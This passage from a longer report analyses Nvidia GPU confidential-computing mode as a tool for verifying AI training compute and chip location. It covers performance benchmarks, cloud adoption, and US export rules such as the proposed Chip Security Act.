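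The prototype ran on CPUs in Amazon's cloud, using a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), compressed to fit. It produced 1.84 tokens, or word fragments, per second, compared with 202 for the same model uncompressed on an ordinary GPU. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a GPU in confidential-computing mode could reduce the overhead to about five times. They also suggest repeating an audit on several manufacturers' hardware, so that nobody has to trust any one of them. However, a single broken system would then expose the model and the test questions.

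Baker and colleagues describe a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined used confidential computing to run safety evaluations. Testing a finished model takes a short time on a few chips, but a regulator verifying its training would have to cover months of work on thousands. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could not verify compliance with rules on data-center computation today, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. Most of that effort would go into separate verification devices and a data center that all sides had inspected, so turning on the existing mode would not be enough.

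### A very large training job on attested GPUs

A hypothetical tenant rents 8,000 H100s for 30 days, in 1,000 servers of eight. Every server uses Protected PCIe, Hopper's version of the mode for eight GPUs, and passes a combined CPU and GPU check. A regulator wants to know whether the tenant trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold.

Intel's service accepts at most eight GPUs per request, so the regulator receives 1,000 separate results for the 1,000 servers. Each result shows that a server has genuine chips, known firmware and a particular software image. The results don't show whether the servers were working on one model or on unrelated jobs, because the mode's protection stops at the edge of the server. The format that Kostal and colleagues propose would not work for even one of these servers, because it assumes that GPUs don't share confidential data directly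 over NVLink, and large training jobs rely on that sharing.

The rental records set an upper limit of about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, the total if every GPU had run at its peak throughout. The job crossed the threshold only if the GPUs averaged more than about 48 percent of peak. Billing records don't show that average, and with the mode on, the provider can't measure it from inside the GPU, so the regulator has to ask the tenant.

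The tenant's software could estimate training compute without any hardware counters. Training is commonly estimated to take six operations per parameter for each token of data, so a model with 100 billion parameters would cross the threshold of 10^25 operations after about 17 trillion tokens. But a tenant who wrote the reporting software could make it report a smaller model, and the attestation would still be valid because it would confirm only that the tenant's software had run.

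The regulator would be in a much better position if the tenant had to use an approved image that recorded every job and that the tenant's own administrators could not change. The CPU's quote could then show that each server had started the approved image. The demonstrations above were all much smaller in scale, and an AI lab might reasonably object to a regulator choosing the software it uses to train its most valuable model.

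Even with such an image, the regulator would have to add up the receipts. The tenant rented 5.76 million GPU hours. If its receipts account for 5 million and it blames crashes and idle time for the rest, it could have run about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations at peak speed in the missing 760,000 hours, a little over a quarter of the threshold. That is too little for a prohibited run, but a tenant with similar gaps at four cloud companies would have enough.

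## Why operators leave the mode off

Confidential-computing mode is off by default, and turning it on requires a suitable processor, recent firmware and a reset. This makes the third premise of the dependence argument, that operators leave the mode off, plausible. But nobody has published the share of installed GPUs that run with it on. The best public evidence is what cloud companies offer for rent and what a few large AI services have announced.

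### What customers can rent

Microsoft's confidential virtual machines with H100 GPUs went on general sale in September 2024, in one American region and one European region. Hande (2024), in *General Availability*, recommended them for small and medium-sized models, such as Llama 2 and the speech-transcription model Whisper. Microsoft lists only one family of confidential GPU machines. It says each machine pairs an AMD processor with a single H100 that has 94 gigabytes of memory, and that customers cannot resize the machine.

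Google's first confidential GPU machines also had one H100 each, according to Google Cloud's *From clicks to clusters*. They were available in three zones (a zone is roughly a data center), one in the Netherlands and two in the American Midwest. Google Cloud's *Supported configurations* lists the same three zones for the H100 and 36 for the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card less powerful than the B200. It lists no confidential machines with the H200 or B200.

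The terms for the H100 are also restrictive. Google Cloud's *Create a Confidential VM instance with GPU* describes two ways to rent one in confidential mode. "Spot" machines are spare capacity that Google can take back at any time, and the "flex-start" plan limits each machine to seven days. A company could hardly build a permanent service on either. Customers can reserve the RTX PRO 6000 or rent it on demand, but they pay an extra license fee for Nvidia's confidential-computing software.

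Smaller cloud companies offer the mode on more powerful hardware. Spheron, which rents out GPUs from partner data centers, supports it on H200 and B200 servers, but only for customers who sign a reservation contract. The partner turns the mode on while setting up the reservation, and GPUs rented on demand come with it off. BriefGlance's *Corvex Achieves Confidential Computing Milestone on NVIDIA HGX B200 Systems* reports that Corvex, another of these companies, put the mode into production on eight-GPU B200 servers in March 2026 and was among the first to do so.

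Customers who want the mode usually get a narrower choice of machines. The lists don't show how many GPUs each company has set aside, so a zone might hold ten confidential machines or thousands.

### Services that have announced they use it

WhatsApp is the best-documented large user of confidential-computing mode. Its messages are end-to-end encrypted, so its owner, Meta, cannot read them, but features such as summaries of unread messages need a model too large for a phone. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes sending the messages to H100s in this mode, attached to confidential virtual machines on AMD processors. Trail of Bits, which audited the system, describes the same combination of AMD and Nvidia technology in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026).

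Meta has also agreed to buy "millions" of Blackwell and Rubin GPUs. Engadget's *Meta will run AI in WhatsApp through NVIDIA's 'confidential computing'* mentions the mode only for WhatsApp, so the deal doesn't show that Meta will turn it on across the rest of its fleet.

NVIDIA says Apple uses the mode on Blackwell GPUs in Google's cloud for some Apple Intelligence features. Google's public list includes no B200s, so Apple either uses the RTX PRO 6000 or has machines that Google does not offer to everyone. If it has such machines, public lists understate how much the large clouds use the mode.

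Other adopters want to protect a model from the customer who hosts it. According to Nvidia, Dell and SpaceXAI use the mode on Blackwell GPUs to let a business run a proprietary model on its own premises without being able to copy it. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reports that Nvidia extended the idea in October 2026 with Confidential Bare Metal, which lets developers of frontier models run them on dedicated servers in other companies' data centers. If the leading labs adopt it, the mode could spread to far more GPUs than it has reached through rented virtual machines, but the product is too new to tell.

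### Surveys

Surveys that suggest wider use don't measure use of the GPU mode specifically. Linux Foundation's *New Study Finds Confidential Computing Emerging as a Strategic Imperative* reports that 75 percent of organizations were adopting confidential computing, based on a survey of more than 600 IT leaders by the research firm IDC. An industry group that promotes the technology paid for the survey. The figure counts organizations adopting any form of confidential computing, so it could include a bank that protects one database on an ordinary processor and owns no GPUs.

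ABI Research's *Hardware-Defined Security* projected slow growth in confidential-computing revenue from 2024 to 2026 because of cost, complexity and low awareness. The firm later judged in *Confidential Computing Expands from CPUs to GPUs, Containers, and Agentic AI* that confidential AI was moving beyond niche use. Neither assessment gives the share of GPUs running in confidential-computing mode, and revenue and the number of organizations are not a sound basis for estimating it.

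### Why the mode slows some work and not other work

The mode encrypts what enters and leaves the GPU but not the calculations inside it, so the slowdown depends on how often a program moves data or commands into or out of the GPU.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, from the company Confidential.ai, has the most detailed measurements. The researchers used one server with eight B200s and two Intel processors. They ran each test twice with the same disks, model and GPUs, once in a confidential virtual machine with the mode on and once in an ordinary one with it off. They restarted the server between runs because leftover activity from one test could distort the next. An early run without a restart showed a 16 percent slowdown for a job that actually slowed by 2 percent.

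With the mode on, the processor's commands to start work on the GPU are slower because they travel over an encrypted channel. Each command took 3.45 microseconds with the mode off and 15.7 with it on, and the added delay of about 12 microseconds doesn't depend on how much work the command starts. When all eight GPUs belonged to one confidential virtual machine, each command took about 31 microseconds.

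A language model produces text one token at a time, and each token takes a full pass through the model. The researchers ran a 9-billion-parameter model on one B200 using vLLM, a popular program for serving language models. vLLM split each pass into about 185 commands, and the mode added 12.3 microseconds to each command, or 2.28 milliseconds per pass. With eight requests running at once, a pass took 4.51 milliseconds with the mode off and 6.79 with it on, so the GPU produced a third fewer tokens per second.

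A busier server would slow down by a smaller percentage, because each pass would take longer while the added time stayed the same. Software can also reduce the slowdown by bundling commands. In a synthetic test with 181 commands per pass, the mode made each pass 141 percent longer when the processor sent the commands one by one, but 4 percent longer when it sent them as a single recorded sequence.

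The mode also slows serving by making the software wait. Serving software normally copies the latest tokens back to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next pass. With the mode on, the copy has to go through a bounce buffer, and the program stops until the copy finishes. Under SGLang, another serving program, the throughput of a B200 handling 64 requests at once fell 39 percent, from 11,137 tokens per second to 6,805. The GPU also drew less power because it was idle more of the time.

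Moving the copying to a separate worker, so that the main program no longer had to wait, removed nearly all of this loss. With this and other fixes, a larger model on one B200 ran within 1 percent of its normal speed at most settings. The worst result was a 6.5 percent loss, with long questions and long answers. The researchers noted that the main serving programs did not yet include the fix as standard. An operator who turns on the mode, sees a 35 percent loss and turns it off may be reacting to a flaw in the serving software.

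Loading a model remains slow because all of its parameters have to cross the encrypted connection. The measured speed was 3.5 gigabytes per second with the mode on and 51.6 with it off, so loading 100 gigabytes takes 29 seconds instead of 2. This hardly matters for a model that stays on the GPU for a week, but it is a serious delay for a service that keeps switching models.

### Older measurements on the H100

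In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) tested such a service on the previous generation of GPUs. They gave one H100 three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and room for only one at a time, so it had to swap models to answer requests. In 20-minute runs, they sent it requests in different patterns, including sudden bursts.

Turning the mode on reduced throughput by 31 to 41 percent. With a 40-second limit on response time, the server answered about 70 percent of requests in time with the mode off and 50 percent with it on. With an 80-second limit, it answered more than 90 percent in time either way.

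Once a model was loaded, the H100 processed requests equally fast with the mode on or off. Nearly all of the slowdown came from loading models, and even with the mode off the GPU spent more than half of its time on work other than answering requests. The result applies to operators who run many small models on a few GPUs, but it overstates the slowdown for those who keep one model in memory.

### Models that span several GPUs

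A model too large for one GPU runs on several, which exchange partial results at every step. On the B200s, encryption reduced the bandwidth of these exchanges by 11 to 18 percent, and a short message between GPUs took about four times as long. Changes to the serving software can't remove this slowdown, but operators can arrange the work to send less data between GPUs.

The Confidential.ai researchers served MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters, on all eight GPUs and measured a loss of about 3 percent with typical long answers. On four GPUs, the loss was 1.5 percent, and the model produced 94 percent as many tokens as on all eight.

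The loss depends heavily on answer length. The GPUs exchange the most data while they process the question, and much less for each token they generate. With questions of about 1,000 tokens, the loss was 14 percent for 256-token answers and about 1 percent for 2,048-token answers. A service that sorts emails into categories would therefore lose more than one that writes reports.

Nvidia's own test had a similar result. *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes running Qwen3.5, a model with 397 billion parameters, on a server with B300s, an upgraded Blackwell chip. Turning the mode on reduced throughput by 1.0 to 7.5 percent across seven levels of demand, from 4 to 256 simultaneous requests, each tested with shorter and longer questions.

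Nvidia advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance with the mode on, but performance fell by 2 percent or less in only two of the 14 settings, and by 3.9 percent on average. Its engineers also used versions of SGLang and a supporting library that included fixes for the mode, and left off an SGLang option meant to speed up communication between GPUs. The performance gap might have been larger if they had compared against a fully tuned server with the mode off.

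Nvidia sells the GPUs, and the Confidential.ai researchers built some of the fixes they tested, so both had reasons to report a small performance loss. But both also published their less flattering results, and their figures for large models are close. A loss of a few percent seems a fair estimate for a well-configured Blackwell server that answers users' questions. Across 10,000 GPUs, a 3.9 percent loss equals the output of 390 of them.

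### Training

Training involves more communication between GPUs, and the mode slows it more. On eight B200s, each training step of a 41-billion-parameter model took 15.8 seconds with the mode on and 13.95 with it off, a 13 percent slowdown. The slowdown was 11 percent for a model of a different design. Training the first model with 8-bit numbers, a format meant to save time, raised the slowdown to 24 percent.

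If the 13 percent penalty held across a training cluster of 8,000 GPUs, the company would lose the output of more than 900 of them. The loss could be greater, because those tests covered a single server. Servers in training clusters commonly exchange data by GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write GPU memory without going through the main processor. NVIDIA lists it as incompatible with the mode, so the data must pass through the main processors at both ends. The Confidential.ai researchers did not measure how much time that adds.

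Google Cloud does not support clusters of its confidential GPU machines. Developers training frontier models, who would lose the most if the mode's overhead is high, therefore have the least evidence about how high it is.

### What else operators give up

Engineers who tune AI software need to know how long each operation takes. With the mode on, Nvidia's profiler, Nsight Systems, stops tracing work on the GPU, and a standard timing function can return negative numbers. Nvidia restricts the timings for the same reason it turns off the performance counters. The restriction also gives unreliable timings to programs that time several versions of an operation and pick the fastest, so Nvidia has switched them to a different clock.

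Operators also lose some ways of dividing a GPU among users. Nvidia's August 2025 release notes list its Multi-Process Service, which lets several programs use one GPU at once, as unsupported in the mode. Customers of Google's managed Kubernetes service cannot split or time-share a confidential GPU, according to Google Cloud's *Encrypt GPU workload data in use with Confidential GKE Nodes*. A company that runs ten light jobs on one H100 might need ten H100s to run them in the mode.

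On Hopper, a confidential virtual machine gets either one GPU or all eight, so a customer who needs four has to pay for eight. Protected PCIe also works only on air-cooled servers.

Protected PCIe has had its own reliability problems. With firmware release 1.6.0, GPUs could lose their connection to the server during startup, and NVIDIA advised operators to use 1.7.0. A more lasting problem is that Protected PCIe cannot change encryption keys while a virtual machine is running. The GPU must never use the same starting value twice with the same key, so if the values run out, transfers fail and the program crashes. NVIDIA's remedy is to restart the virtual machine, which an operator would not want to do in the middle of a month-long training run.

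Updates also need more coordination. Owners can ordinarily run some newer versions of CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, on an older driver, but not with the mode on, according to the August 2025 notes. Meta writes the firmware versions it accepts into the software of its WhatsApp virtual machines, which shut down if a GPU reports any other version. This is good security practice, but Meta has to release new software before it can update the firmware.

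A large cloud company can handle all of these tasks. Under Google's instructions for its confidential GPUs, the customer does much of the work, including installing the driver, turning on encryption modules in the operating system and restarting the machine. The customer can script these steps, but every extra step and unsupported feature is a reason to leave the mode off when nobody has asked for it.

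### Little to gain when the owner runs its own work

Many operators may leave the mode off mainly because it solves a problem that others have. A company running its own models on its own servers would gain some protection against a dishonest employee or a hacker who took over the host, but its training run would take 13 percent longer.

Meta owns both the servers and the programs that handle WhatsApp messages, but it still uses the mode because it has promised users that Meta itself cannot read their messages, and attestation helps outsiders check that promise. Apple gives its users a similar assurance about their requests. An AI lab that trains a model on public and licensed data has made no such promise, so it doesn't have this reason to use the mode.

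The mode also protects only the copies of a model that run on Nvidia's GPUs. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a newsletter article by elsiejang1, reports that Anthropic trains and runs its models on Amazon's and Google's chips as well as Nvidia's, and that OpenAI has arranged to use AMD and Broadcom chips. It notes that Google's own AI chips, TPUs, did not support confidential computing, and Google Cloud does not let customers attach them to confidential virtual machines. A thief would target the least protected copy, so a lab that secured only its Nvidia GPUs would benefit less from the effort.

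### What newer hardware changes

Blackwell removed some of these obstacles, and Nvidia says Vera Rubin will remove more. The NVL72 version of Vera Rubin puts 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 of Nvidia's own Vera CPUs in one rack, and Nvidia says confidential computing covers the CPUs, the GPUs and the links between them.

| Reason to leave the mode off | Hopper | Blackwell | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
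| Few GPUs can work together under protection | One, or eight with unencrypted links | Up to eight, with encrypted links | 72, with encrypted links |
| Server needs a suitable processor | Yes | Yes | Processors come with the rack |
| Traffic with the processor is slower | Yes | Yes, but better software hides most of it | Nvidia promises little loss |
| Traffic between GPUs is slower | No, because it is unencrypted | Yes, by 11 to 18 percent | Nvidia promises little loss |
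| Direct network transfers are blocked | Yes | Yes, in the servers tested | Not stated |
| Detailed profiling is unavailable | Yes, by design | Yes, by design | Not stated |
| Owner runs its own work and gains little | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The block on these network transfers may not be permanent. An industry standard called TDISP would let a confidential virtual machine accept a GPU and a network card as trusted devices, so the two devices could exchange data directly without a bounce buffer. The Confidential.ai researchers expected this to recover much of the lost speed, but the hardware and drivers for it were not yet available on their servers.

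These improvements do little for owners of Hopper GPUs, the generation that Nvidia's tools attest only with the mode on. Some of the software fixes might help, because Gu and colleagues found a similar encrypted command path on the H100, but neither Blackwell test included a Hopper GPU. The slowdown would hardly matter for a brief identity check, but workload attestation needs the mode on for the whole job, so the entire job would run slower.

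Nvidia has published no benchmark for the mode on Vera Rubin. In its overview, the company promises "near-unencrypted performance" across the rack but warns that results depend on the workload and configuration. When Nvidia advertised 98 percent for Blackwell, it published tests that outsiders could compare with their own. It will need to publish similar tests to support a figure for Vera Rubin.

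It is also unclear whether the new platform changes the default. VentureBeat reported that the NVL72 encrypts every connection in the rack, which could mean it always does so or only that it can. In its overview, Nvidia tells customers to identify the workloads that need protection and secure them "with a few keystrokes", which suggests they will still have to choose.

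## Purchase and export conditions in force or proposed

A seller or government could give operators a reason to turn on confidential-computing mode by making it a condition of buying or exporting GPUs. Nvidia recently set a new condition for some customers, and Congress is close to setting one for exporters. Both conditions concern the location of chips, and neither mentions the mode.

### Nvidia's condition for overseas neoclouds

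On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialize in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia described the service as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export agency. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites after shipment.

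Nvidia gave no start date or penalty for refusing, and did not specify whether the requirement covers GPUs that neoclouds already own. Its obvious sanction is to stop selling, as it did with Megaspeed. That threat would worry a company that wants next year's chips, but not one that has already diverted its chips and plans no further orders.

The requirement does not cover American cloud companies' overseas data centers, companies that buy GPUs for their own use, or the server makers and resellers that handle chips before a cloud company gets them. It might not have caught the scheme that prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case.

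Fleet Intelligence attests only Blackwell and newer GPUs, and only with confidential-computing mode off, so Nvidia's condition works best for an operator who leaves the mode off. A neocloud with only H200s could install the agent on every server and comply fully without providing any signed evidence. A neocloud with B200s would lose daily attestation for any GPU on which it turned on the mode for a customer.

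Nvidia said the service currently covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. That is fewer than Megaspeed alone reportedly imported, and about half a percent of the frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten counted worldwide. Nvidia did not break the number down by generation, and Fleet Intelligence can probably attest only some of these GPUs.

Nvidia announced GPU tracking and a compliance chief the day before Huang was due to face Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress*, cites Bloomberg's view that this was a shift from the company's earlier opposition to tighter controls. One reseller with a hub in Malaysia told Martin that it would gladly promise to use the tracking tool if that helped its customers get approval for GPUs. Nvidia did not offer this exchange, which only the US government could grant.

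### The Chip Security Act's route into the defense bill

The idea of a legal requirement predates Fleet Intelligence. In 2025, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who once designed chips as a particle physicist, told Reuters that much of the technology for tracking chips was already built into Nvidia's products. Independent experts Reuters interviewed agreed. Foster was planning a bill to track exported chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up.

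In May 2025, Foster and Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act. It would require high-end chips to have "security mechanisms" to detect smuggling or exploitation, according to Fortune (2025).

Supporters of the Chip Security Act then looked for a larger bill to carry it. The National Defense Authorization Act, which sets US defense policy, has passed every year for more than half a century. In late June 2026, Huizenga offered the Chip Security Act as an amendment to the House version, and the House passed that version on July 22, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026).

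*Tech* (2026), a July news item that Sen. Jim Banks's office posted, reported that the act was due to go into the Senate manager's amendment, a package of changes that a bill's leaders assemble. It also reported significant opposition from the technology industry. By then the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced a version.

On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills in the defense package. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported the next day that congressional leaders expected to release the package within days. Congress nearly always passes the defense package, but as of December 4 the act was not law and the negotiators had not released the final text.

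Huizenga's June amendment is the best guide to what the final text of the Chip Security Act may contain, but negotiators could have changed it since, as they did the two companion bills. They shortened the AI Overwatch Act's ban on selling Blackwell-class chips to China from two years to 18 months. In the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment, they replaced a ban on servicing certain machines in China with a requirement for US permission. Faisal's summary of the Chip Security Act, "location tracking or inventory monitoring", suggests that it still offers more than one way to comply.

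### Four ways to comply

Under Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, the Commerce Department would require a "chip security mechanism" for any advanced data-center chip that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism has to allow reliable checks on whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip to a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or to another country that Commerce names. The definition includes four kinds:

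- **Inspections.** Someone periodically audits or takes an inventory of the chips at the customer's approved site.
- **Company statements.** A US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another company that Commerce considers reliable periodically confirms that all its chips are accounted for. The company must keep continuous and secure control of the chips, including during repair and disposal.
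- **Ping-based location verification.** A trusted landmark server checks the chip's location with the help of secure software or firmware.
- **Other mechanisms.** Commerce may accept any other method, or a combination of methods, that can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

The amendment uses "attestations" to mean company statements, which do not involve a signature from a GPU. A compliance officer could provide one for H100s that are unplugged, so a news report that the act would accept "attestations" does not imply that any chip will sign anything.

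Inspections and company statements would work for every chip generation, whether the mode is on or off. Location checks that depend on a signature from the chip are harder for Hopper. The amendment does not require the chip to sign the timed reply. Commerce would have to decide whether to require this when it defines "secure", and a weak definition could let an operator use a decoy server.

Commerce could also vary the required mechanisms by region and company. For example, it might accept a statement from Microsoft about a data center in Malaysia but require location checks from a local neocloud nearby.

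### Deadlines and limits

If the president signed the June text on December 31, 2026, Commerce would have until late July 2027 to send Congress a report recommending mechanisms. It would have to propose regulations by late September and issue the final rule by the end of that year. The act would limit the rule to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the act becomes law.

This limit favors tools that already exist. Commerce could plausibly call Fleet Intelligence's daily attestation of Blackwell GPUs feasible. A firmware update extending that attestation to Hopper would be harder to fit within the limit, unless Nvidia could show by then that it worked.

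Stronger requirements could come later. Commerce would have to assess possible improvements within two years of the act's passage and then annually for three more years, including the cost of defeating each method at scale and its effect on chip performance. It would have up to two years after each assessment to require any improvement it considered appropriate. Under the same hypothetical signing date, the last requirement could come as late as 2033.

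The amendment also lists things that the act does not direct Commerce to do:

- require anything that may hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or a geofence (a control that stops a chip from working outside a permitted area), or that meaningfully weakens its cybersecurity
- require location verification that needs physical changes to hardware
- apply the requirements to chips in the United States
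- regulate companies that only manufacture chips for others, or chips not meant for AI data centers.

Because the act rules out requiring hardware changes, the differences between chip generations matter more. If Hopper's limit turned out to be in the silicon, Commerce could not use the act to order a redesign for location checks, although few companies would redesign a 2022 chip anyway. Opponents of requiring confidential-computing mode could also cite the act's protection for a chip's functions, since the mode slows some work.

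Excluding chips in the United States leaves a gap. An exporter who declares a shipment would have to provide a mechanism, but a smuggler who buys servers in California and ships them out under a false description would not. Unless Nvidia built the same software into every chip it sold, including those for American customers, a stolen or diverted chip might be unable to report.

These limits do not clearly stop Commerce from acting under other laws, because they are rules for interpreting this act, and another provision preserves Commerce's existing enforcement powers. Commerce could also waive the act's requirements, but only after finding that they unduly burden American competitiveness and conflict with national security, and that its other powers could not adequately deal with competing foreign chips. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

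### Chips that are already abroad

The June text requires a mechanism when someone exports, re-exports or transfers a chip. The amendment adopts export law's definition of an in-country transfer, which is a change of end user or end use within one country. An H100 that has been in the same Malaysian data center since 2024, with the same owner doing the same work, would therefore probably not need a mechanism.

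The act's enforcement powers are broader. Commerce could verify the ownership and location of any covered chip that a company "has exported", in whatever way it thought appropriate, and keep a record of each chip's location and current user. It could also require information for that record from anyone involved in the chip's design, sale, distribution or physical security. Commerce could therefore inspect an H100 already abroad or require information about it, but the act would not clearly make the owner install new firmware.

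Huizenga's text also lets the final rule require companies to report to BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that nobody has diverted a chip, including when there is evidence of tampering. Companies would first get a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. This grace period would help an honest operator whose GPU failed attestation because of a repair, but a dishonest operator could use it to prepare an excuse. Breaking the rules would violate the main US export-control law, whereas Nvidia has named no penalty for breaking its sales condition.

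### The remote-access rule

On November 15, 2026, while Congress was negotiating, the Commerce Department released a rule on who may use chips remotely. It took effect four days later. Its stated purpose is to keep companies from getting around export restrictions by renting computing power in third countries (BIS, 2026).

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the BIS rule requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to those companies' subsidiaries. Businesses like Megaspeed's may now need a license if their data centers in Southeast Asia rent chips to Chinese companies on a large scale.

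The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion. Buyers with a US headquarters or parent company can qualify for an exclusion if the exporter reports the transaction. Nvidia has said it will apply the remote-access rules worldwide.

BIS did not mention attestation in its announcement. The rule depends mainly on who the customer is, and attestation cannot show who owns the company renting a GPU. A chip in Johor could pass every identity, firmware and location check while its operator broke the rule. The cloud company's contracts and customer screening are better evidence of compliance, and they remain available when confidential-computing mode hides the customer's work.

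BIS can attach conditions to individual licenses, so it could use them to require technical evidence. For example, a license for a data center in Thailand might require the owner to enroll in Fleet Intelligence. That condition would apply only to that license holder, and nothing in the agency's announcement suggests that BIS intends to make it standard.

### Licensed H200 sales to China

The US government has allowed some H200 chips into China. The licensing policy that Commerce adopted in January 2026 requires independent testing of the chips in the United States and adequate security procedures at the buyer. Testing before shipment can confirm that a chip is the approved model, but neither condition requires signed attestation from the chip after a Chinese customer has installed it.

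These conditions may affect few buyers for now. According to Faisal, Washington still considers H200 sales case by case, but Nvidia has stopped selling the licensed chips and told investors to expect no revenue from China. But it made $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips.

If sales resumed, the Chip Security Act could require a security mechanism even on H200s exported legally to China, because it covers exports to any foreign country. The H200 is a Hopper chip, so it would produce signed evidence only if its Chinese owner turned on confidential-computing mode.

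Chinese regulators would probably object. In the summer of 2025, they summoned Nvidia over the H20, an earlier chip for the Chinese market, citing claims by unnamed American experts that the company had mature technology for tracking and disabling its chips. They also cited US lawmakers' call for tracking, Fortune reported. Nvidia strongly denies that its products contain backdoors, according to The Decoder. Huizenga's amendment would let Commerce adapt the rules for countries with data privacy laws or laws that require data to stay in the country, but this would not remove the regulators' suspicion.

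### How the conditions would apply to one company

A hypothetical Malaysian neocloud bought 2,000 H200s in 2025 and has ordered 1,000 B200s for delivery in January 2028. In this example, Congress has passed the June text, Commerce has met its deadline, and Nvidia applies its requirement to chips the neocloud already owned.

| Condition | The 2,000 H200s | The 1,000 B200s |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence requirement | Unsigned readings | Signed measurements every day, if the mode is off |
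| Remote-access rule | Possibly a license, if the company sells significant computing to Chinese firms | A license to import them, and possibly another if it sells significant computing to Chinese firms |
| Chip Security Act, June text | Answers to Commerce's questions about owner and location | An accepted mechanism, such as periodic inspections |

The company could meet all three conditions without turning on confidential-computing mode. The H200s, the older and larger part of its fleet, would get the weakest checks.

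### Supporters and opponents

Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the effort to put the Chip Security Act in the Senate's defense bill. Warren argued that every chip leaving the country "should be tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". Her wording suggests a label that stays with the chip, but under the June text, a visit from an auditor would be enough. The White House had not taken a public position on the bills when Banks's office posted its July news item.

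The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the act in March 2026. The association called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article.

Foster disputes this, based on private conversations. He told MIT Technology Review that when he discussed technical safeguards with Nvidia's representatives, they reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". But he acknowledged they never put anything in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account. Foster also sponsors the bill, so his recollection is weaker evidence than a test or a written answer would be.

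The association and Nvidia's representatives could both have been right, because feasibility depends on the mechanism and the chip. Inspections are established and tested. Daily signed measurements from Blackwell GPUs are new, but Nvidia already provides them. The association has a better case against signed location checks on a large fleet of GPUs run by uncooperative operators. The public evidence for those checks is a small demonstration on H100s. Foster's account does not specify which of these mechanisms Nvidia's representatives thought they could provide, and an answer for Blackwell might not apply to Hopper.

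Cost is another point of disagreement. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports that CSET found ping-based verification would be the most cost-effective option. That supports putting it in the act, but a company deciding for itself might still prefer a periodic statement, which needs no landmarks or new firmware.

Nvidia has also questioned how much smuggling there is to prevent. In October, when MIT Technology Review asked whether Fleet Intelligence could stop smuggling, the company replied that governments and the media had found only "insignificant diversion", a "drop in the bucket" beside China's domestic computing power. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that the cases known from indictments and press investigations alone amount to about 15 percent of China's total computing power at the end of 2025. *Should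 We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites another estimate of more than 450,000 advanced chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025.

Foster plans to go further than the act he sponsored by introducing a bill next year that would require a license to operate an advanced GPU and a check that the license is valid before the chip can connect. This revives his original idea of stopping unlicensed chips from starting up, which the June text does not direct Commerce to pursue. An inspector's visit or a company's statement would not satisfy such a bill, because the check would have to happen each time a chip tried to connect.

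## Whether the mode itself could be made a condition

Neither Nvidia's requirement nor the Chip Security Act mentions confidential-computing mode, but Nvidia could require the mode in its terms of sale, and the Commerce Department could require it in export licenses. The act would be a poor fit for such a rule because a chip security mechanism has to help show whether anyone has diverted a chip, and the mode by itself doesn't send information to anyone.

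A seller or government could also set a weaker or stronger requirement than using the mode. It could require buyers to own chips capable of attestation, to return signed reports at intervals, to keep the mode on, or to run only software that a regulator has approved and can recognize from attestation.

| Condition | What it would prove | Which chips could comply | Cost to the buyer | How a breach would show |
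|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own chips able to attest | The buyer ordered a suitable model | Hopper and later | None beyond the choice of model | On the invoice, and never again |
| Return signed identity and location reports | Which chip answered, with what firmware, and how far away it could be | Blackwell and later; Hopper only with the mode on | Small for Blackwell; two resets per report for Hopper | A late, failed or implausible report |
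| Keep the mode on | The GPU was protecting its user's work when it answered | Hopper and later, in servers with suitable processors | A few percent of output for serving large models, more for training, and new servers for some | A report that shows the mode off, or no report |
| Run approved attested software | Which software ran on that machine | Same as for the mode | The mode's costs, plus some control over the software | Wrong measurements, or gaps in the job records |

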